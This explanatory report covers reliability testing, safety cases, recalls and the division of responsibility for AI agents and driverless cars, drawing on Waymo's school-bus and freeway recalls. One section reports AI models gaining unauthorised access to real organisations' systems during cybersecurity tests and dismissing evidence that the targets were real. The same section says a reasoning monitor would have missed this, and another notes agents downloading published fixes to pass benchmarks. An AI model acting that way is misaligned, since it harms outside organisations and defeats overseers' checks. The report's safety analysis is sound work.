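The harness can affect both how much work a model completes and how well it follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured compliance with banking conduct rules. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model could read the policy only by searching for it. A bank that relied on the first figure but used the second harness would have nearly three times as many errors as it expected.

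A harness can also raise the score by making the difficult decisions itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that this hides the differences between models. The score fairly measures the complete product, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if the builder later let it make those decisions.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%. A check that corrects 80% of the errors cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.2% per step, which raises the chance of success to 0.998^100, or 82%. To succeed in 99% of tasks, the agent would need an uncorrected error rate of no more than about one in 10,000 steps.

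In practice, errors often share a cause. An agent that misreads the assignment may get most of that task's steps wrong, then make no errors in the next task. If errors cluster in fewer tasks like this, more than 37% of tasks succeed at the same average error rate.

A cause of error shared by the agent and the check has the opposite effect, lowering the chance of success. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the check shares, and the check catches none of those but 80% of the rest. The uncorrected error rate is then 0.6% per step, and the chance of success falls from 82% to 55%.

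Perception has the same problem. A car's cameras take many pictures of each pedestrian, so the perception model has many chances to detect them. If it misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss the same person in five frames in a row only once in 100,000 cases. But the model may miss some kinds of pedestrian in every frame, perhaps people crouching to pick something up, because its training images contained almost none. If they make up one in 1,000 pedestrians, the model will fail to detect about 100 times as many people as the calculation predicted.

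With this flaw, the model detects the pedestrian in 89.9% of frames instead of 90%, so the component score barely changes. Testers can find the flaw by scoring each kind of pedestrian separately, if they think to include crouching people. A simple guard with its own sensor can also help, because it doesn't need to recognise what an object is.

### Repeating an agent's task

A single successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it will do so again. Researchers therefore repeat each task and measure how often the agent succeeds. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts. For a shop whose agent changes live prices, the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

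Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose that agent A always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of success at every task. If each task is attempted five times, A succeeds every time on 80% of tasks, but B does so on only about 33% (0.8^5). The builder can find out which tasks A fails and avoid giving it those tasks, but can't do the same for B because it might fail at any task.

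In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging over the tasks. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. They also test whether agents cope with tool timeouts, renamed data fields and reworded instructions, and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They found that these qualities improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over two years. The study came out in February and doesn't cover the latest models.

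In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail across runs.

Consistency alone isn't enough, since an agent can make the same mistake every time. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task fully right on three attempts out of three. Rerunning the agent and taking a majority vote won't correct that kind of failure.

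Measuring rare failures takes many more attempts. If the shop's agent completes 300 varied test migrations without an error, its engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on migrations like those. They would need about 30,000 clean runs to establish a rate below one in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety violations out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe the other 1%.

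### Covering scenarios and searching for rare failures

A car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a child running out from behind a bus at dusk. Testers therefore list the conditions in the operating domain and check that their tests include them. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, ten road layouts, six kinds of road user and three speed ranges make 3,600 combinations. Testers can't run them all in detail, so they might cover every pair of conditions and then concentrate on the most dangerous combinations.

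It's also easy to collect the wrong data. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum sampled images from two datasets published by comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot. They found that 46.4% of the images from one dataset and 42.4% from the other were outside openpilot's stated operating domain, most often because they showed an intersection. The shares in the full datasets are probably lower, because half of each sample consisted of images for which versions of openpilot gave very different steering outputs.

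Of the images that caused disagreement, 30.8% in one dataset and 26.4% in the other were inside the operating domain. Hildebrandt and colleagues treated a difference of more than 45 degrees in steering angle as a sign that at least one version had failed, so the stated domain included conditions that at least one version apparently couldn't handle. The domain's wording was also vague, and the researchers had to agree on rules for terms such as "sharp curve" before they could classify the images consistently.

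Coverage helps only with conditions that someone has listed. In rare-event search, an algorithm looks for failures by varying the weather, the traffic and the timing of a pedestrian's steps until the simulated car crashes. Anthony Corso, a Stanford researcher, compares it to a video game in which a crash counts as winning. The search can aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Stanford HAI explains that the first aim is too easy for city driving because some bizarre situation will always cause a crash.

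Testers can estimate the probability of a rare collision by making the event that leads to it common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian steps out late at one crossing in 10,000, and the car hits one in 50 of these pedestrians. Ordinary simulation would produce about one collision in 500,000 crossings. Testers can instead have a pedestrian step out late in every run. In 1,000 runs they would see about 20 collisions, a rate of 2%. They then divide this rate by 10,000 to get the same one in 500,000.

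The method saves a lot of computing, but the answer depends on the figure of one crossing in 10,000 and on how the simulated pedestrians move. If late steps are five times as common near a school, so are the collisions. Failing to find a crash is also weak evidence of safety unless the search can find crashes that the testers already know about.

### Simulators and critics that share the driver's blind spots

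A simulator can leave out the same thing that the driving model fails to recognise. Waymo builds its driving model, its simulator and its critic (software that rates the driving) from the same foundation model. The critic picks out poor driving from real trips, engineers train the driving model on better alternatives, and the simulator and critic then test the correction.

Waymo's driver, simulator and critic share a foundation model, so an improvement in one can reach the other two, but a mistake could spread in the same way. If the foundation model treated people in bulky carnival costumes as street decorations, the driver wouldn't slow down for them, the simulator would rarely make one step into the road, and the critic wouldn't flag close passes. The test results would all be good despite the flaw. There is no evidence that Waymo's system has this flaw, but agreement between the three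 parts would be weak evidence that it doesn't.

Waymo's design includes some protection because its simulator and critic also use readable objects and road maps, so ordinary code can calculate whether a simulated car touched a simulated person. That check works only if the simulation includes the person. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation or driving with a test operator can replace experience without a driver. Even with that experience, if the critic alone selects which real events engineers see, they can miss events that fall in its blind spots.

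Engineers can measure this risk by giving the critic known failures, found by people or unrelated software, and counting how many it flags. They should also watch a random sample of the trips it rated as good and compare the critic's results with complaints and damage reports.

Software agents also overlook their own omissions when they check their work. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to collect documents for an event. One participant had sent a declaration, which was still valid, and later a revised résumé. The agent downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked only the files it had selected, so it found no problem. A better check would start again from the original emails.

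### The test environment as a system

A test environment has its own components, permissions and interfaces, and any of them can make a result misleading. Liu and Han let the agents use the web in early runs. In 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published solution to the bug it was supposed to fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model.

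The scoring software can be wrong too. Sediqin and colleagues checked 84 recorded passes to see whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again, whether the answer came from the agent's own work, whether the agent had reported the outcome honestly, and whether the result was stable over five runs. Only 19 passes met all four criteria.

A faulty test environment can also harm people outside it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 past runs. The two organisations it had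 managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in runs that its first search had missed. These cases are separate from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

In hazard analysis terms, both companies had a wrong process model of the environment, and they passed the mistake to the models through the prompt. The models had permission to attack whatever the exercise contained, and the prompts did not limit which systems that included. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring and a careful check of every route to the internet could have exposed the problem sooner.

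Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it revised this view after studying the first three incidents more closely. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that session, the model usually continued. Keeping the tests off the internet would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models concluded about their surroundings. Better judgement by the models could also have prevented harm after the isolation failed.

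The most serious case also shows the danger of a critic that relies on the model's own account. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed this incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that claim. Other safeguards, including a monitor that blocks actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

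It is hard to test whether newer models would behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, the model originally involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

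Engineers can check the test environment's isolation without running a model. Before each series of tests, they can have an ordinary program inside the environment try to reach a harmless outside address they control, and cancel the tests if it succeeds. A separate network monitor should stop the run if any traffic leaves the environment later, since someone may change a setting after the first check.

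## Deciding whether to release the system, keep it running or withdraw it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects test results to the builder's decision about whether to release a product. Good results don't settle that decision on their own, because each covers only one part of the product or one set of conditions. The main value of a safety case is that other people can check each step of the argument for mistakes.

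### A safety case for database migrations

Suppose the online shop wants its coding agent to write migrations for the live database. An engineer will approve each script and a separate program will run it. The shop will accept wrong prices after no more than one migration in 500. Its engineers divide this requirement into four claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent writes a faulty script at most 2% of the time | 1,000 varied test migrations |
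| A trial run on the test database exposes 90% of faulty scripts | 200 scripts with planted faults |
| The engineer rejects half of the faulty scripts that pass the trial run | Planted requests among real ones |
| The separate program never runs a migration twice | Inspection of its code, and tests with forced timeouts |

If all four claims hold, 2% of scripts are faulty, a tenth of those pass the trial run, and the engineer approves half of the faulty scripts that pass. That makes one wrong migration in 1,000, which is half the limit.

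The engineers can find the weakest part of the process by replacing each figure in turn with a pessimistic one. If the agent writes twice as many faulty scripts, or the engineer trusts the trial run and rejects nothing, the result is one in 500, which is the limit. If the trial run exposes only 60% of faulty scripts, the result is one in 250, twice the limit, so the trial run is the weakest part. The 60% figure is quite plausible, because the engineers planted the faults themselves and the test database contains only invented customers. If the live database also has ten-year-old orders in a different format, a script could ruin those and still pass the trial run.

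The shop could run its trials on a copy of the live database with the personal details removed, or check a sample of prices after every migration. It should also look for cases that the four claims don't cover, such as an employee changing prices by hand while a migration is running.

Feakins and colleagues wrote a safety case for a language model that steers a car, and marked the steps in the argument they couldn't complete. They focused on the hazard of steering too late, either because the model is slow or because it doesn't do what the driver intends. They couldn't specify how a safety monitor would work, and their tests undermined the claim that the model responds quickly enough. The fastest of four models took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and a car at 30 mph travels about 25 metres in that time. The slowest model once took 105 seconds. Newer models may be faster,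 but the claim would still need evidence about the slowest response, which an average doesn't show.

### What the vehicle standards require

| Standard | Danger it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Rate each hazard by severity, exposure and how easily people could control it, then apply stricter engineering to the worse ones |
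| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing is broken, because the design falls short or people misuse it in foreseeable ways | Find the conditions that trigger the harm, reduce it, and look for conditions nobody has listed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in a vehicle's AI components | Set safety requirements for the AI, and cover its data, training, testing and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 | Any danger from an autonomous product | Write a safety case for the whole product, have independent assessors examine it, and track measures in service that would show a claim is false |

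ISO 26262 covers failures such as a broken brake controller, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a failure. The driving system in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe reported no failure, so its delay before braking falls under ISO 21448, as does the fact that it did not assign the pedestrian the goal of crossing the road. Feakins and colleagues place slow responses from a language model under the same standard.

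ISO/PAS 8800 is less helpful for a model that refuses or misinterprets instructions. It has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that fits human values and the intent behind the system. It suggests, among other measures, specifying the values the AI should follow. When a carmaker buys a language model, this usually means writing plain-text instructions, which only weakly limit what the model does.

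UL 4600 doesn't set a crash rate that a product must beat. A company can follow the standard closely and still reach a poor decision if it accepts a weak argument.

Software agents have no widely used equivalent of UL 4600. Builders instead combine security reviews, staged releases and general AI risk standards with AI companies' published reports on their models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system: it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, outside controls would stop it, it wouldn't try, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

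The same arguments apply to smaller harms. An agent that can only read a public timetable is safe because it can do so little, while the safety of the shop's agent depends on controls. A builder who buys a model can rarely argue that it wouldn't try to cause harm. Carmakers could once trace a purpose-built model from data collection to testing, as Feakins and colleagues point out, but they have little information about how an AI company trained a general-purpose one. That makes the choice of model and the checks around it more important.

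### How much a clean record shows

Once a system is running, its record is also evidence. Suppose a car has the same small chance r of some event in every mile. The chance of no events in n miles is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn). If no events occur, the 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy. If nothing goes wrong in 50,000 miles, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than one event in about 17,000 miles, which is a little more than an average American drives in a year. The mileage alone therefore can't establish safety.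 A draft of the rules by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, also required makers to "explain why that evidence supports the claim" that the risk is reasonable.

Fortune reported that Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the company's results as 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

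The injury figure is precise because it is based on many crashes. If comparable drivers had three injury crashes per million miles (an invented rate), they would have 810 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 146. With a count that large, chance alone would make the reduction vary only from about 79% to 85%. Serious crashes are rarer, so their figure is less precise. If, again with invented numbers, comparable drivers would have had 60 and Waymo had three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

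Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven in the US, so 270 million miles at the national average would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below that average. To show that the rate is half the average, its cars would have to drive 500 million miles without a death.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody suggests the Waymo caused the crash, but human crash statistics also include stopped cars. Counting this crash raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

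The large drop in serious crashes is indirect evidence of fewer deaths, because a car that never drives drunk and rarely speeds avoids two major causes of both. However, a driverless car could kill people in unusual ways that don't appear in its record so far, such as driving at speed through a group of road workers.

### Objections to the comparison with human drivers

The figures for human drivers come largely from police reports, which miss many minor injuries, whereas driverless car companies have to report crashes to federal regulators. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. If they raise it too much, Waymo will look safer than it is. But serious crashes rarely go unreported, and Waymo's reported advantage is larger for those crashes.

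Critics also object that the average driver is a low bar, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo responds with a comparison of insurance claims that it made with the insurer Swiss Re. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, which covered 25.3 million miles. It addresses the objection about old cars better than the one about drunk drivers, because the drivers of recent models may also include drunk drivers.

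Road type matters because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, but those crashes happen at higher speeds. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on ordinary streets in the same cities, and adjusted for the areas where the cars drove most. The comparison is fair for those streets but is poor evidence about freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides only in November 2025 and has since paused them twice.

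The hardest objection is that the 270 million miles come from many software releases, and only the latest one is on the road. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, a new release would need more than two years without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the national average. Even at twice that pace, Waymo would replace the release long before it had driven enough miles.

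Waymo can reply that its reported reduction in injury crashes has stayed near 80% as its mileage has grown, so its updates evidently don't make injuries common. That record supports the way Waymo develops and tests releases, but it doesn't rule out a new fault in a particular release, especially a fault that hasn't yet injured anyone.

### What to retest after an update

An update can cause a failure in a feature that nobody changed. Waymo's cars have long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while children were getting on or off. Tests of prediction accuracy alone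 could easily have missed this, because the danger came from how the older feature used the new predictions.

A builder therefore needs to retest whatever uses the output of the changed part, as well as the part itself.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same request leads to a different action, a refusal or a slower answer | Whole tasks, several times each, with the slowest responses, garbled input and planted instructions |
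| Harness | A shorter time limit makes a finished job look like a failed one | Timeouts, retries, permissions, logs and what survives compaction |
| Map | A closure is missing, or an old one is still marked | Routes through the changed area, and cases where the map and sensors disagree |
| Tool or permission | Two harmless permissions combine to cause harm | The hazard analysis for the new combination |

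The safety case helps to keep the work manageable by showing which claims need new evidence when the model changes. The shop's claim that its separate program never runs a migration twice doesn't depend on which model writes the script, so the existing evidence for it still holds. The claims about faulty scripts and the trial run need new evidence, because a different model may make different mistakes.

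A supplier can also change the model that a product uses. Some model names refer to whatever version is current, so the builder should request a fixed version where possible and record which version answers each call. When the supplier announces that it will withdraw that version, the builder can send copies of real requests to the new one, without carrying out its actions, and compare its responses with the old version's. The builder can then give the new version a small share of real work while keeping the old one ready to take over again.

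A builder should test every new model in its own system, even if the model scores higher on the supplier's tests. When Feakins and colleagues ran four models in the same voice-control program, GPT-5.2 agreed most often with the program's simple keyword rules, on 21 of 30 commands, but agreement with those rules doesn't mean that an action is safe. In one run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recogniser returned an empty string for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model still chose a lane change to the left. The tests for each new model should therefore check that empty input produces no action.

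### The school bus recall

Waymo's engineers identified the school bus fault in October 2025 while investigating a rise in school bus incidents. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

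NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. It had no other reports then, but it judged earlier incidents likely because the cars drove so many miles. Other incidents soon became known, and Austin's school district documented 19.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district told NHTSA about five more illegal passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo had done so. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its corrected cars already handled school buses better than human drivers.

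That may be true. In the Austin case where a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. But drivers who break a law meant to protect children are a low standard. Avoiding schools for a few hours a day would also have cost Waymo much less than a general suspension.

NHTSA opened a query into the recall on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query isn't a finding that the repair failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential.

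The incident rate could have fallen sharply even if most of the incidents happened after the correction. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction reached every car, and about 35 weeks of school have followed. If just over half of the incidents fell in those 35 weeks, the weekly rate dropped by about three quarters. If NHTSA's count ends in March 2026, about 14 school weeks after the correction, the rate dropped by only a third. The fleet also grew, so the rate per mile improved more than either figure suggests. Without the dates and the mileage, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the true drop.

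Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and Waymo is cited only if somebody records the violation.

The correction may also have worked as designed without solving the problem, because it stopped cars from continuing forward to get out of a bus's way but not from following a remote assistant's wrong answer. A builder should judge a repair by how often the dangerous event happens, whatever the cause, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger in both cases.

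### The freeway recalls and California's ban

Waymo had similar trouble with its freeway repairs in 2026. The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn, the incident and vehicle counts come from the later filing, as reported by Rivers, and the date of the software update comes from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

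| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it can handle planned closures better |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 12 June | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles with no remedy ready | The restriction stays in place |
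| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in all its driverless cars | Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles | The cars stay off freeways while Waymo develops a remedy |

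Some press accounts give other dates. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return of freeway service in late July, a month later than the date in Waymo's filing.

In May, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the school bus fault, the car tried to avoid blocking the bus, which is a sensible goal, when something else mattered more. Engineers can look for conflicts between goals by listing pairs of the car's goals and testing situations in which both apply.

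The June software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Public accounts of the autumn incidents don't show whether the old fault remained or a new one appeared.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones on Route 101. It also paused driverless freeway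 rides in its other markets, where California has no authority.

None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a collision, but so few cases are limited evidence. The 3/n approximation is too rough for a sample this small. The exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 24%, so the record is compatible with a collision in nearly one in four such incidents. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't contradict the DMV, because that rate averages over millions of miles in which no car met a road crew.

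Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that didn't respond properly to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a collision prompted this recall. The car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

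Recall reports can also be too reassuring. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), required eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the repair. Every Waymo vehicle under the recall had received it within two weeks, but the cars could still enter closed lanes.

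### A procedure for a system in service

The builder should write down before release what will make it restrict the system. After an incident, people who want to keep the service running will find reasons why this one doesn't count. The builder needs records of:

- the version of every model, harness, map and settings file in use at the time;
- what the system received, what it proposed, what the checks rejected and what happened;
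- each request to a person, the answer and how long it took;
- how often the system met a dangerous situation, even if it handled the situation well.

Without that count of encounters, nobody can tell whether a repair lowered the rate. The builder also needs reports from outside the company. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event from the school bus fault, but there were outside sources too: NHTSA acted on a media report, and Austin's school buses carried cameras. The shop could likewise compare its agent's logs with customers' complaints about prices.

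| Event | Immediate restriction | Who can order it | Evidence that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car enters a lane closed for road work | No driverless freeway driving in any city | The safety officer on duty, or the regulator | A known cause, tests on recorded and new closures, then a set number of closures met with a safety operator in the car |
| A car passes a stopped school bus | No driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times | The same | The same for school buses, counting incidents from every cause |
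| A migration leaves wrong prices | The agent can draft scripts but not submit them | Any engineer on call | A replay of the failure, then new trials with planted faults on realistic data |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the tested version, or drafts only | The harness, automatically | The full set of tests for a new model |
| Logs or a runtime check stop working | No actions that rely on them | The harness or car, automatically | Proof that the check catches planted faults again |

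One person should be able to restrict the system without asking permission, but lifting the restriction should take two people, including someone who didn't work on the repair. The builder should name these people before release. Emergency services may also need the power to restrict the system. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the state's new rules let emergency officials direct a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

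A restriction should be as narrow as the evidence allows. If Waymo's injury figures are right, passengers who switch to human-driven cars during a suspension are more likely to be in an injury crash. Keeping the cars off freeways, or out of heavy rain, removes one danger and leaves most of the service running. In the spring, after its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA.

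Evidence for lifting a restriction should be measured in encounters with the relevant hazard rather than miles, because most miles don't test the repair. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 closed lanes a month and the company will accept at most one entry a month. The entry rate can then be no higher than one in 2,000, so by the 3/n rule the company needs about 6,000 closures in a row without an entry. Drives with safety operators can supply some of these, and simulation can add more if it reproduces the known failures. The California DMV requires evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain, but it hasn't published a number like this.

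Full withdrawal is necessary when the builder can't confine the danger to one function or place, or can't detect when the event happens, because a partial restriction won't help. It is also necessary when the system fails again after a repair and nobody can explain the second failure, because that means the builder's account of the cause was wrong or incomplete. The shop would then have engineers write migrations instead of its agent until it could explain both failures.

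## Assigning responsibility among suppliers, builders, operators and users

The online shop can withdraw its migration agent without asking anyone, because its engineers control the harness, the permissions and the database. In most products, several companies and people share that control. If a car's voice assistant misunderstands a request and turns off the lights, the company that trained its language model may know why, and the carmaker decides which functions the assistant can use. The driver may be the only person who can turn the lights back on in time.

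Before deciding what each party must do, a builder should work out what each one can know, change and stop, because a duty protects nobody if the party that has it can't carry it out.

### What each party can do

The integrator is the organisation that builds a model into a product. The operator runs the product, as a robotaxi company runs its fleet.

| Party | What it can know | What it can change | What it can stop |
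|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | How it trained and tested the model, and what other customers report | The model and its version | Access to the model, if it runs on the supplier's servers |
| Integrator | The whole design, and how it performs in tests | Tools, permissions, runtime checks and the questions the product asks people | The product, by an update or recall |
| Operator | Where the product is running and what goes wrong there | Staffing, settings and operating domain | The service or fleet |
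| User | The task, and whatever the product displays | The request, and sometimes the settings | One session or trip, if there is time |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and the vehicle's question | The answer | Usually nothing |

One company can have several of these roles. Waymo builds its driving system, runs the fleet and arranges the remote assistance. A company that writes its own harness around a model it bought is both integrator and operator.

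### Matching duties to powers before release

For each dangerous command in the hazard analysis, the builder can name one party that has to notice the problem and one that has to act on it. The builder then checks whether each party has the information, skill, time and control to do so. If either doesn't, the builder can supply what is missing, give the duty to someone else, or withhold permission for the command.

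Suppose a company makes one engineer responsible for checking every script its agents submit. A proper check takes ten minutes, so the engineer can do 48 in an eight-hour day. If the agents submit 400 that day, the engineer has 72 seconds for each, and the company needs more engineers or fewer scripts. Otherwise the log will contain 400 approvals, and after an accident it will look as though a person properly checked every script.

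Companies can create the same problem through terms of service that make users responsible for reviewing an agent's work, even if those users lack the expertise to judge it.

Duties that two parties share can go undone. A supplier may test its model on ordinary tool calls and assume the integrator will test timeouts, while the integrator assumes the supplier already has. It is safer to make one party responsible for each test and require the others to give that party what it needs. The contract should also set deadlines, such as how much notice a supplier must give before changing a model.

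### Who keeps which records

The records a builder uses to decide when to restrict a system can also help establish responsibility. Several companies may hold them, so the contract should specify who keeps each record and who can see it after an accident.

| Question after a failure | Record that answers it | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The complete input, including any summary that replaced earlier messages | Integrator or operator |
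| Which model answered? | The exact version and its unedited output | Supplier and integrator |
| Who allowed the action? | Every change to the permissions, with a name and a reason | Operator |
| What did the approver know? | The screen as it appeared, and the time until the answer | Operator |
| Did anyone know about the weakness? | Warnings from the supplier, test failures and earlier complaints | Supplier, integrator and operator |
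| Who was driving? | When the system switched on or off, and any request to take over | Carmaker or fleet operator |

The clocks also have to be synchronised. If a car's clock is three seconds ahead of the remote assistance centre's, investigators may not be able to tell whether the car moved before or after it received an answer.

The party being blamed for an incident shouldn't hold the only copy of the records. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla said it could not find some of the car's data, and an expert for the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer. The case reached a jury six years after the crash. Builders can't keep all routine logs that long, partly for privacy reasons, but they should save everything relevant as soon as they learn of an incident.

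### The EU AI Act's duties along the supply chain

The EU AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The provider is usually the integrator and the deployer is usually the operator. Most of their duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A coding agent that maintains a shop's website would usually not count as high-risk.

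Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents for ten years and the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. If a system doesn't comply, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act also requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

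Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. This division of responsibility broadly follows what each party can do, since only the provider can build a usable stop control and only the deployer can staff it. However, the engineer with 72 seconds per script might meet all three requirements and still have too little time. Deployers must also give overseers "the necessary support", which could include enough time, but the article sets no limit on workload.

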